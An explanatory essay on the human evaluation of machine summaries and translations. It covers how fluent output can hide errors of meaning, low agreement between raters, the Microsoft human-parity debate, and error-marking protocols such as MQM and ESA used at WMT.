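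Overall, the raters liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally. But agreement between raters was just 0.07, barely above chance, because each rater consistently preferred one or the other. One rater had also written summaries for the study and, like the other writers, paraphrased heavily, yet preferred the model's summaries, which copied long passages, 57 percent of the time. When raters were asked which summary contained more facts, agreement rose to 0.32, which is still modest but suggests that a narrower question leaves less room for taste.

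### Readability mistaken for content

Nearly all systems produced fluent text by the time of these studies, which makes it hard to tell how much fluency contributes to a rating, but earlier systems varied more in fluency. At the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, the successor to DUC, experts rated 100-word summaries of ten related news articles from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate the summaries from eight of these systems again.

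One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening of the most recent article, up to 100 words. Its summaries read well because journalists had written them as continuous prose, while the other systems tended to pull sentences out of context. But it ignored the other nine articles. Experts and crowd workers both gave it their highest score for linguistic quality, 6.70 and 7.78 respectively. The experts ranked it sixth overall, with 3.64, while the crowd workers ranked it first, with 7.06.

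Every system had the same word limit, so length is not a plausible explanation. The workers put the baseline in a near tie for first, with the next system scoring 7.03, but that is still far from sixth. Gillick and Liu suggest that the workers had trouble separating content from readability. When the workers rated content separately, the baseline came fourth.

Lack of expertise may not be the only cause. The workers saw two references instead of the articles, and their ratings were very inconsistent. Differences between workers accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their overall scores, while differences between systems accounted for only 5 percent. For the experts, the figures were 28 and 13 percent. The experts were not especially consistent either. When the same expert unknowingly scored two identical summaries, the overall scores matched only about half the time.

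### Checking one clause at a time

If raters rely on a general impression of a summary, an obvious remedy is to have them judge small parts of it separately. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tried this in *LONGEVAL* for the faithfulness of summaries of about 200 words. They surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of such summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole.

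In one experiment, researchers split summaries into short units, mostly clauses. Three raters decided whether the source supported each unit, and a summary's score was the share of supported units. When raters scored whole summaries on a 100-point scale, the typical spread between them was 18.5 points for summaries of science fiction stories and 11.8 for summaries of biomedical articles. Scoring by unit reduced the spread to 6.8 and 7.3 points. Checking a random half of the units ranked the summaries almost the same way as checking all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so the method can be made less expensive.

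Part of this improvement comes from averaging. An average of 30 yes-or-no answers varies less than a single overall rating because individual errors cancel out, even if the rater is no more accurate. The whole-summary ratings of the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the whole-summary ratings had not led to a wrong ranking.

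Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) found in *STORYSUMM* that raters can agree closely and still miss a great deal. They collected 96 summaries that the GPT and Claude models of the time had generated from amateur short stories, and asked different groups whether each summary was consistent with its story. Mechanical Turk workers judged 97 percent of the summaries consistent, Upwork freelancers 64 percent, and the researchers themselves 45 percent.

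Three freelancers checked every sentence and found 35 unfaithful summaries. Their agreement was 0.85, which researchers normally consider almost perfect, yet they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries eventually found. The researchers identified the rest through their own review and a round in which GPT-4 suggested possible errors to another group of freelancers. GPT-4's suggestions also convinced raters of errors that didn't exist, which the researchers had to filter out by hand.

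Many of the missed errors were small and appeared in otherwise accurate sentences. In one story, a man rejects the heroine's advances and his husband insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. A reader who remembers the story only roughly won't notice the error.

These results cast some doubt on the very high faithfulness scores in Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' study, which also used Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers accepted 99 percent of the best GPT-3 model's CNN/Daily Mail summaries but only 37 percent of the references for the BBC articles, so they were not approving everything. But they may well have caught the obvious errors and missed the subtle ones. News is also easier to check than fiction, because it states most of its facts outright.

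### Unfaithful summaries that raters accept

As models improved, their errors became harder to spot. Subbiah and colleagues called an error hard if one of the three freelancers checking that sentence missed it. Of the unfaithful summaries those freelancers found, 6 of 15 from the older models and 15 of 20 from the newer ones were hard. *UniSumEval* (2024) reports a similar trend in sentences that an automatic checker passed as correct. Human annotators found errors in 1.8 percent of these sentences from systems that predate large language models and in 2.8 percent of those from the leading commercial models.

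The most recent evidence comes from four collections of human labels that researchers already rely on. Zhang, Feng and Zhou, whose work on averaging bias found that human verdicts often resemble an average over sentences, also searched these collections for specific mistakes. They picked out summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which five language models all flagged the same sentence or sentences as unsupported, or each flagged at least one. These made up 2 to 40 percent of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator then checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

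The human check was necessary because some language models systematically mark too many errors and others too few, as *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found for short hotel descriptions. Even with the check, the sample cannot show how many errors the original raters missed, because it includes only sentences on which all five models agreed.

Fluency is also only one possible reason for the original raters' mistakes. They may have overlooked an error because the sentence read smoothly, or noticed it and decided the summary was good enough. Some of the confirmed errors were stray navigation text from web pages, which is not fluent. None of these studies compared smooth and clumsy versions of the same false claim, so the evidence that raters accept unfaithful summaries is stronger than the evidence that fluency is the cause.

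Fluent errors in medical summaries may be hard to notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on AI summaries of patient charts. Most of the feedback was positive, although inaccuracies were common. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the chart said "moderate". Both words fit the sentence, but they can lead to different treatment. The physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

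Raters can catch such errors when they go back to the source. In the study of simulated patient records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening diabetes control. The explanation was plausible because this is a common reason for raising a dose. A clinician who reviewed the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug well, and that blood sugar control had not yet been retested.

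## How fluent translations hide errors of meaning

Most people who rely on machine translation can't read the source language, so they can't check a translation the way a clinician can check a summary against the patient's record. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because Facebook had mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so its wording gave no sign of the mistake.

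### The first separate scales

In 1966, researchers were already rating translations separately for intelligibility and fidelity, which correspond roughly to fluency and adequacy. That year ALPAC, a committee advising US government agencies on machine translation, published *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* by John Carroll of Harvard, which treats these as the two main characteristics of a translation.

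Carroll used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines. His raters were 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read it well. Each rater first saw a translated sentence alone and scored its intelligibility from 1 to 9. The rater then saw the original, or a careful English version of it for the students, and scored how much it added to what the translation had conveyed, so a high score meant low fidelity. Carroll told raters to give a 9 whenever the original completely changed or reversed the meaning.

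Averaged over a whole translation, the two ratings were almost perfectly related. The more intelligible a translation was, the less the original added. Carroll (1966), in a fuller paper also called *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, concluded that for practical purposes intelligibility ratings alone would do. But he also found individual sentences that broke the pattern. One sentence in the book meant "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton". These are four of its translations, with the average scores of three raters from each group:

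| Translation | Students: intelligibility | Students: added by original | Russian readers: intelligibility | Russian readers: added by original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, human: "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton" | 8.33 | 5.67 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Quick, human: "However, it is not every machine that is referred to as an automatic machine" | 8.67 | 1.33 | 9.00 | 1.33 |
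| Machine: "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine" | 7.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.33 |
| Machine: "However far not each machine is called an automatic device" | 7.00 | 2.33 | 7.67 | 3.00 |

The book says that some machines are not automata, but the published translation says that none of them comes close. The two machine translations are clumsier but get the meaning right.

Both groups noticed something wrong with the published version, but neither penalized it heavily. The averages were 5.67 and 4.33, so at most one of the three raters in each group could have given it a 9. The others may have read the sentence as an awkward way of saying the right thing.

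Carroll advised evaluators to keep the second rating as a safeguard. The two scores for a typical sentence added up to about 10, so a sum well above 10 would be a sign that a translation reads better than its accuracy warrants. For the published version, the sum was 14 among the students and 12 among the Russian readers.

### Raters who did not know the source language

The US defense research agency DARPA returned to the problem in the 1990s. At first, a panel of three professional translators for each source language graded the output for several kinds of error, which took 26 minutes per passage (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993, *Evaluation of Machine Translation*).

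The evaluators then tried a cheaper method with nine raters who did not need to know the source languages. For adequacy, the raters compared the output with a human translation, one fragment at a time, and judged how much of the human translation's content the output contained. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence was well formed. Rating a passage took 11 minutes for adequacy and 4 for fluency, and the ratings distinguished the systems more sharply than the panels' had. The best and worst systems were the same under both methods.

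Adequacy now meant agreement with an English reference. Nonprofessional translators produced the references for this trial, and White and his co-authors planned to repeat the trial with professional translators.

The method had become routine by January 1994. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that 30 evaluators made an average of 769 judgments each in a single day. The evaluators answered comprehension questions about all their passages, then rated the passages for fluency, and finally compared them with the references for adequacy. This order kept the references from influencing the fluency ratings. But by the time evaluators scored adequacy, they had formed an opinion of how each passage read and were probably tired.

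The comprehension questions sometimes gave a different result from the ratings. Of the three systems that translated from Japanese without human help, Lingstat had the highest comprehension score, 0.509 out of 1, but the lowest scores for both fluency and adequacy. Systran had the lowest comprehension score, 0.386, and tied for the highest adequacy. All three produced very poor translations, so these differences may not mean much. Still, rating how much meaning came through is not the same as testing what a reader understood.

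### Two scores that moved together

In the following decade, several evaluation campaigns adopted a pair of five-point scales, one for fluency and one for adequacy. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) lists NIST's evaluations, a speech translation workshop and the 2006 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT, now a conference). At WMT, research groups translate the same texts and the organizers compare the results. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) used human ratings on both scales for the 2006 workshop's six language pairs.

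Raters used the adequacy scale to judge whether a translation expressed all, most, much, little or none of the reference's meaning. The fluency scale ran from "flawless" through "non-native" to "incomprehensible". The scales overlap at the bottom because a rater who finds a sentence incomprehensible can hardly say it expresses most of the meaning.

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, checked how well the adequacy and fluency scales worked. More than 100 people spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments of various kinds. For each of twelve combinations of language pair and text type, the researchers ranked the systems by average adequacy and again by average fluency. Correlations between the two rankings were between 0.71 and 1.00, with a mean of about 0.89. The researchers suspected that people had trouble separating the two qualities,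 and that the distinction itself might be false.

Their correlations are weaker evidence than this suggests. Each one compares five to eight systems, using averages over many sentences. The systems that preserved more meaning may also have produced more fluent text.

The published scores also show that raters distinguished somewhat between fluency and adequacy. Saarland University's system scored higher for fluency than for adequacy in all ten comparisons it took part in, after an adjustment for how strictly each judge scored. On English-to-German news commentary, for instance, it scored 0.273 for fluency and 0.186 for adequacy.

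Low agreement between raters was a more serious problem. Agreement was only 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, where 0 is chance. Raters had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one score from the next, so many made up their own rules. When they instead ranked several translations of a sentence from best to worst, agreement rose to 0.37, and each sentence took 20 seconds instead of 26. Callison-Burch and his co-authors therefore recommended replacing the two scales with rankings.

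WMT used rankings for its official results from 2008 to 2016. A ranking is easier to produce, but it doesn't show whether a rater preferred a translation for its meaning or for its style. This mattered less while the translations with better style were usually also the more accurate ones.

### Why neural systems write fluent mistakes

Most systems in those years were statistical. They typically divided the source sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each, and searched for the best arrangement. They had to account for every source phrase, and they usually copied unknown words into the output unchanged. A language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, helped make the output more fluent. But it usually considered only a few words at a time, so the parts of a longer sentence often didn't fit together.

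A neural system instead works as follows:

1. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into a set of numbers.
2. A second part, the decoder, uses these numbers and the words it has already produced to assign a probability to every possible next word.
3. The system adds a likely word and repeats the second step until the decoder selects a marker that ends the sentence.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

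P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | word 1, source) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, source) × …

The decoder predicts each English word from the source and the English words before it. It learns from millions of example translations which words can follow which in good English. If the source contains a rare expression or concerns an unfamiliar subject, it may do little to narrow down the next word. The preceding English words then largely determine the choice, so the chosen word fits the sentence but not necessarily the source. Later words have to fit this one, so a mistake can grow into a coherent false statement.

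Suppose a neural system translates the German for "The bridge stays closed until Monday because inspectors have found two cracks" as "The bridge stays closed until Monday." English sentences often end after a day of the week, so the system may be quite likely to stop there, and the basic procedure doesn't check whether anything remains untranslated. The reader gets a complete sentence and never learns about the cracks. A statistical system would have had to account for the second clause, even if the result was "because inspectors two cracks found have".

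One German sentence in Callison-Burch and colleagues' evaluation was a question about whether the US could sustain its occupation if it couldn't provide food, health care and other basic services to Iraq's people. One system's translation reversed the roles and made the Iraqis the providers, with "if the Iraqi people do not food, health care" and, at the end, "can offer". Readers could tell something had gone wrong. A neural system that made the same mistake might write "if the Iraqi people cannot provide food, health care and other basic services", which is good English and a plausible thing to ask.

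*Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) reports a fluent translation whose content was invented. A Chinese sentence from a talk said that crow parents also teach their children such skills. A neural system that had not been trained on talks translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". About 11 million of the system's 36 million training examples were film subtitles, where such a line would fit. After further training on talks, the system produced a sentence about parents teaching their children. A statistical system that had not been trained on talks also kept the main idea, but in poor English.

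A Farsi sentence in the same study, meaning roughly "have smarter incentives", shows the difference even more clearly. One statistical system left a word in Persian script in the middle of its translation, an obvious error. A neural system wrote "there 's a lot of gamers".

Large language models also produce text one piece at a time, each depending on what came before, so they can make all three kinds of mistake. A model that interprets the source language more accurately should make fewer of them, but those that remain will be at least as fluent.

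### How readers' trust responds

Martindale and Carpuat studied how people's trust in a translation system changes after they see a bad translation. They expected a misleading translation, one that is fluent but wrong, to reduce trust more than a clumsy one. They based this on an earlier face-recognition experiment, in which people lost more trust in a computer's suggestions after accepting one that proved wrong than after rejecting one.

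They recruited adults in the United States through a survey company and told them about a single translation system. In fact the translations of news came from several systems that had taken part in WMT in 2016. Each participant saw five of them, one after another. The first three were good and the same for everyone. The fourth depended on the group, and the fifth was again good and the same for everyone. The analysis covered 89 people:

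- 29 saw another good translation in fourth place.
- 32 saw a disfluent translation of the same passage.
- 28 saw a misleading translation of the same passage.

For each translation, participants first saw only the machine's version. They rated their trust in that translation and in the system, and chose between two statements of what the text meant. Then they saw a human translation and reported whether their trust had changed. For the misleading translation, the answer counted as correct was the one that matched the machine's mistaken version. Martindale and Carpuat excluded anyone in that group who answered differently, so everyone who remained had taken in the false meaning.

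Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 in the group that saw the disfluent translation, a statistically significant drop, but recovered fully after the next good translation. Trust fell by only 0.21 in the group that saw the misleading translation, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Participants even rated the misleading translation itself slightly higher after they had seen the human version, up from 3.00 to 3.11, although this difference could easily be chance.

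Martindale and Carpuat suggest that people either care more about fluency than adequacy or find adequacy harder to judge. The second explanation seems more likely. The survey did not ask participants again what the text meant after showing them the human translation, so some may never have noticed the contradiction. Participants also had nothing to lose by being misled, and would probably have been less forgiving if they had acted on a false translation.

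The disfluent translation was also a poor test of fluency alone, because raters had given it fairly low marks for adequacy too, though higher than its marks for fluency. Half of the people who correctly answered all the other questions about meaning got the question about this translation wrong. Losing trust in a system whose output you can't understand is reasonable and doesn't show an excessive concern with style.

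The groups also differed before they saw any translations. In the group that would see the misleading translation, 57 percent had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31 percent in the group that would see the disfluent one. With only one translation of each kind, something particular to the passage could also have affected the result. Trust dropped in all three groups after the third translation, which raters had judged good.

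The survey shows that a fluent error can leave trust almost unchanged, even when a correct translation is on the screen. It is too small to establish how often this happens or how much less such errors harm trust than clumsy ones do.

WMT stopped collecting fluency ratings in 2017, partly because they correlated so strongly with adequacy ratings that one score seemed enough. Martindale and Carpuat argue that if raters respond mainly to fluency, a score labeled "adequacy" may really measure overall quality.

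### How often fluent but inadequate output occurs

In the human ratings from WMT 2016, Martindale and Carpuat found 434 potentially misleading translations out of 43,911, or about 1 percent. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about 39 percent of 50-sentence articles would contain at least one, and a reader would have no way of knowing which sentence it was.

A year later, Martindale and her co-authors tried to count such output automatically. They called a translation fluently inadequate if a program scored it above a fluency threshold and below an adequacy threshold.

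The fluency score compares how likely each word is in its context with how common it is in general:

word score = −log(probability after the preceding four words) / log(probability overall)

A word that makes up one in every 1,000 words of English scores −1/3 if it has a 1 in 10 chance of coming next, and −5/3 if the chance is only 1 in 100,000. Scores closer to zero mean more natural text. The program averaged the middle half of a sentence's word scores so that one or two odd words would not skew the result. The researchers set the threshold so that 90 percent of human translations would pass as fluent.

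For adequacy, they combined BLEU, a standard metric that counts matching words and phrases, with a new measure based on meaning. The new measure sorts words into clusters of similar meaning and counts the clusters:

similarity = (clusters in translation + clusters in reference − clusters in both combined) / (clusters in both combined)

If the translation and the reference have six clusters each and nine when combined, their similarity is (6 + 6 − 9) / 9, or 0.33. If they have nothing in common, they have twelve clusters when combined and their similarity is 0. The program classified a translation as inadequate only if its scores on BLEU and the new measure were both below set thresholds. The researchers chose these thresholds by pairing human translations of unrelated sentences and making sure each measure rejected 99 percent of the pairs.

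They then built 36 systems that translated into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. Each language had three statistical and three neural systems. They trained one of each type on general text, one on transcripts of TED talks, and one on both. All 36 translated the same 1,982 passages from TED talks.

No system produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning more than 2 percent of the time. The neural systems consistently did so more often than the statistical ones, even though the neural system had the better overall BLEU score in all 18 pairings of the same language and training data. The highest rate belonged to the neural system for Chinese that had trained only on general text. Rates fell when a system trained on general text was further trained on talks. This fits the earlier finding by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles that neural systems tend to stray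 from the meaning of the source when they have too little relevant training data.

The method can err in both directions. In a test on translations that people had rated, only 61 percent of those the program labeled fluent were fluent, compared with 57 percent of all translations in the test. The program was therefore not much better than labeling every translation fluent, and the true rates could be lower than its estimates.

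But because the researchers set the adequacy thresholds with unrelated sentences, the program finds only extreme failures, such as the line about going to bed. It would almost certainly pass "The bridge will close on Monday because inspectors have found two cracks", which shares nearly all its important words with a correct translation. The rates therefore leave out most small errors in otherwise accurate sentences, though such errors are probably more common and harder to notice. The rates also describe systems from 2019, which are long out of date.

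### Raters who can read the source

Readers who see only the translation cannot detect a fluent error, and Martindale and Carpuat's survey suggests that they may miss it even when given a reference translation. It is less obvious that people who know both languages would also miss such errors, and there is less evidence that they do.

Carroll's readers of Russian gave mild scores to the sentence about automata, and they also disagreed with one another much more about fidelity than about intelligibility. Among raters of the same sentence, the variance of scores was 3.27 for how much the original added to the translation and 1.75 for how intelligible the translation was. The students, who compared two English sentences, showed a similar gap. Judging meaning is apparently harder than judging style even with the original at hand, which leaves more room for a general impression to influence the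 score. The readers of Russian did spend longer on each sentence than the students, perhaps because knowing Russian encouraged them to study the translations more carefully.

The raters in 2007 could see both the source and a reference, but their fluency and adequacy scores were still correlated. The Saarland scores suggest, though, that raters were not simply giving each translation the same score for both.

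Martindale and colleagues suggest that clumsy wording may lead raters to score a translation's adequacy too low. This could produce the same correlation as missing errors in smooth translations. None of these studies had bilingual raters score the same error in both a smooth and a clumsy translation, so they cannot show which happened.

More recent evidence shows how much a judge loses by ignoring the source. Shayegh and colleagues trained one model to predict fluency errors from the translation alone, and another to predict adequacy errors from the translation and its source. They then tested whether each model could identify the better of two systems from WMT's 2023 and 2024 evaluations.

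When one system was better in both adequacy and fluency, the model without the source chose it 84 percent of the time, and the model with the source chose it 93 percent of the time. When adequacy and fluency favored different systems, the annotators' total error scores favored the more adequate one 86 percent of the time, but the model without the source chose the more fluent one 78 percent of the time. A judge who looks only at the translation can therefore seem quite reliable as long as the more fluent system is also the more adequate one.

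These results are for trained models, not people, and the total scores partly reflect heavier penalties for errors of meaning. But the systems also differed more in adequacy than in fluency. Their average adequacy scores had about three times the variance of their average fluency scores, and the difference remained after accounting for how much each system's scores varied from sentence to sentence. A reader without the source could not see the main differences in quality among these systems.

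## How translation evaluation changed to catch fluent errors

A rater who sees only "The bridge will close on Monday" cannot know that the German source read "until Monday". Between 2008 and 2026, WMT's organizers several times changed what raters saw and how they answered, and other researchers tested further changes. Some changes gave raters the source or the rest of the document, and others had them mark each error instead of giving an overall impression.

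### From rankings to a 100-point scale

Until 2016, WMT ranked translations against each other. A ranking doesn't show how good any translation is, since the best of five could still give the wrong day. In 2017, WMT switched to direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and scores its adequacy from 0 to 100 with a slider. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) attributes the change partly to an earlier finding that raters were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one.

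In 2020, WMT had crowd workers compare translations into English with a reference translation. For translations out of English, researchers and translators compared the output with the source text instead.

A reference translation may lead raters to favor translations with similar wording, regardless of meaning. The evidence is mixed. Gain and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which the reference influenced raters who didn't know the source language, and a 2017 re-examination that found no significant effect.

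### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) describes the evaluation and defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for human ones.

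The researchers used direct assessment with the source instead of a reference, asking bilingual crowd workers to rate how accurately each translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese sentence. Three workers scored each translation, and the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to identify careless workers. These controls were stricter than WMT's at the time.

The sentences came from WMT's 2017 test. Microsoft's best system, Combo-6, which combined the output of nine models, averaged 69.0. A new human translation that the researchers commissioned averaged 68.5. WMT's own human translation averaged 62.1, about the same as the best system from the 2017 competition, at 62.3.

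A small or noisy study often misses a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that two translations are equally good. Hassan and colleagues had at least 1,827 scores for each system, but these came from three rounds of rating the same sample of sentences, mostly by the same workers, so the second and third rounds added less information than new sentences would have. On three other samples, none of the differences was significant on its own, but the human translation scored higher than Combo-6 every time, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points.

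### Judging whole documents

The crowd workers had rated single sentences in random order. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether this had hidden a difference between Microsoft's human translation and Combo-6's output. They recruited professional translators with at least three years of experience, who saw both versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie.

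Four translators had the Chinese source and judged adequacy. Another four saw only the English versions and judged which was better English. Both groups rated isolated sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The table shows how often they chose the human translation, excluding ties.

| | Isolated sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, with the source | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
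| Fluency, without the source | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The translators who judged adequacy had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they rated isolated sentences, so hiring professionals was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. They preferred the human translation when they read whole articles.

One of the articles was about a new app. The human translation always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one sentence may accept "WeChat mobile" as a reasonable name, but someone reading the whole article will wonder whether these names refer to the same app. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep the name consistent.

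When judging whole articles, the four translators preferred the human translations for adequacy. The preference was statistically significant but not overwhelming. The test treated their choices as independent, although they had all judged the same articles. Agreement between raters was also low, from 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

The preference for the human translation was stronger for fluency, judged from the English alone, than for adequacy. This surprised Läubli and his co-authors, because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural systems. They suggest that the translators who judged adequacy, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been more comfortable with the machine's literal style. Whatever the reason, this result makes it unlikely that smooth English explains the original finding of parity.

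### Testing on text written in the source language

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reported another problem. Only half of the 2,001 sentences in WMT's test were originally Chinese. The other half came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for the test, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In samples of equal size, the ratio of different words to total words was 13 percent higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese.

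Toral and his co-authors had two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers rank the human translation alongside those from Microsoft and Google Translate. The raters read each document in order and could see the source sentences before and after the one they were judging. Toral's team turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better, using TrueSkill, a method developed for ranking video game players.

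| Source text and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals saw a larger gap than the researchers did and agreed with each other more (0.25 compared with 0.13). With only two professionals, this is weak evidence about translators in general, but it fits an earlier study with 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did.

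The researchers also reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings. On text originally in Chinese, crowd workers had scored the human translation about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine's. This difference was not quite significant in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06), but it was significant in a model of only the ratings for originally Chinese text. On text originally in English, the machine scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. The choice of sentences may therefore have been enough to produce the appearance of parity, even with Microsoft's raters scoring sentences in isolation.

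The human translation was also a fairly low standard. One line reads "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that the translation was the work of inexperienced translators or a poorly edited machine translation. They recommended that future evaluations use professional raters, whole documents, text originally written in the source language, and references that experienced translators write from scratch.

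### Marking each error with MQM

Even a professional who reads the whole document may score a smooth translation too highly when asked only for a number from 0 to 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two EU projects, instead requires the rater to highlight every error and label its type and severity, and the score is then calculated by formula. A pleasant style can't raise the score directly, though it may still lead the rater to miss an error or judge it leniently.

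Freitag and his co-authors proposed these penalties for research on translation, with a lower total meaning a better translation:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |
| Passage too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 in total |

Suppose a system translates the German sentence about the bridge as "The bridge will close on Monday , because inspectors has found two cracks." A rater might mark three errors:

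- "will close on Monday" is a major mistranslation, for 5 points.
- "has" is a minor grammatical error, for 1 point.
- The space before the comma is a minor punctuation error, for 0.1 points.

The total is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. Correcting the grammar and punctuation would make the sentence read perfectly but lower the penalty only to 5.

The clumsy version, "The bridge stays until Monday closed, because inspectors two cracks found have", has two word-order errors. It beats the smooth mistranslation if the rater considers both minor, for a penalty of 2, but loses if the rater considers both major, for a penalty of 10. The guidelines allow either choice, since they define major errors as real translation or grammar errors and minor ones as smaller imperfections. Freitag and colleagues' raters called most grammatical errors minor, including about 95 percent of those in translations from English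 into German.

### How expert error marking changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to WMT's 2020 translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each language pair, they chose ten sets of translations, including two or three human ones. Six professional translators, three per passage, marked the errors with the whole document available. The researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals rate the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

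These are the ranks of six of the ten English-to-German translations:

| Translation | WMT's ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

WMT's raters had ranked Human P last, but both groups of professionals ranked it ahead of every machine. Human P was unusual because linguists had made it by rewording existing references as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. This mistake differs from being misled by fluency, and it lowers the ratings of natural human translations.

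The change was even greater for Chinese to English. WMT's crowd workers, who compared translations with a reference, had scored one human translation and eight machine translations, and ranked the human one last. Under MQM it beat all eight machine translations, with an average penalty of 3.62 compared with 5.03 for the best system. The WMT and MQM rankings were negatively correlated.

For ranking whole systems, the raters' expertise seems to have mattered more than marking errors. Professionals using the simple scale produced almost the same ranking as MQM, while crowd workers using that scale did not. For individual passages, however, the professionals' simple-scale and MQM ratings had a correlation of only about 0.5.

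Freitag and colleagues measured the other methods by how well they agreed with MQM, which assumes that MQM is right. The separate group of professionals reached similar rankings without MQM's error categories or weights, which makes this assumption more plausible. Most of the automatic metrics tested agreed with MQM better than WMT's human ratings did.

### Error spans at WMT

MQM is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking systems reliably would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a simpler protocol of the same name (ESA). Raters highlight each error and mark it as major or minor, without classifying its type, and then score the translation from 0 to 100. Looking for errors first is meant to make this score better informed. In tests, ESA was 32 percent faster than MQM, and raters agreed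 more and didn't need training in MQM's categories.

A score calculated only from the highlighted errors worked less well than having raters highlight errors and then assign a score. But because the final score is again a judgment, a rater's general impression of the text can influence it. Two raters may highlight the same mistranslated day and still score the translation 40 and 80.

Professional translators used ESA to evaluate WMT's 2024 systems, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). Popov and colleagues had other people rate some of the English-to-Russian translations again, comparing seven of the best systems and one human translation.

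| Raters and protocol | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Distinct groups of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house evaluators, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, new protocol | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The last column shows how many statistically distinct groups of systems the overall scores could separate. The in-house evaluators used nearly the same instructions and interface as WMT's raters but marked five times as many errors. Some of the extra marks may be fussy or wrong, but the better separation between systems suggests that many were useful. Asking people to highlight errors apparently helps little if they spend only half a minute looking for them.

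WMT used ESA again in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) says the budget covered human evaluation of only about 18 systems for most language pairs. The rest received their official ranking from automatic metrics.

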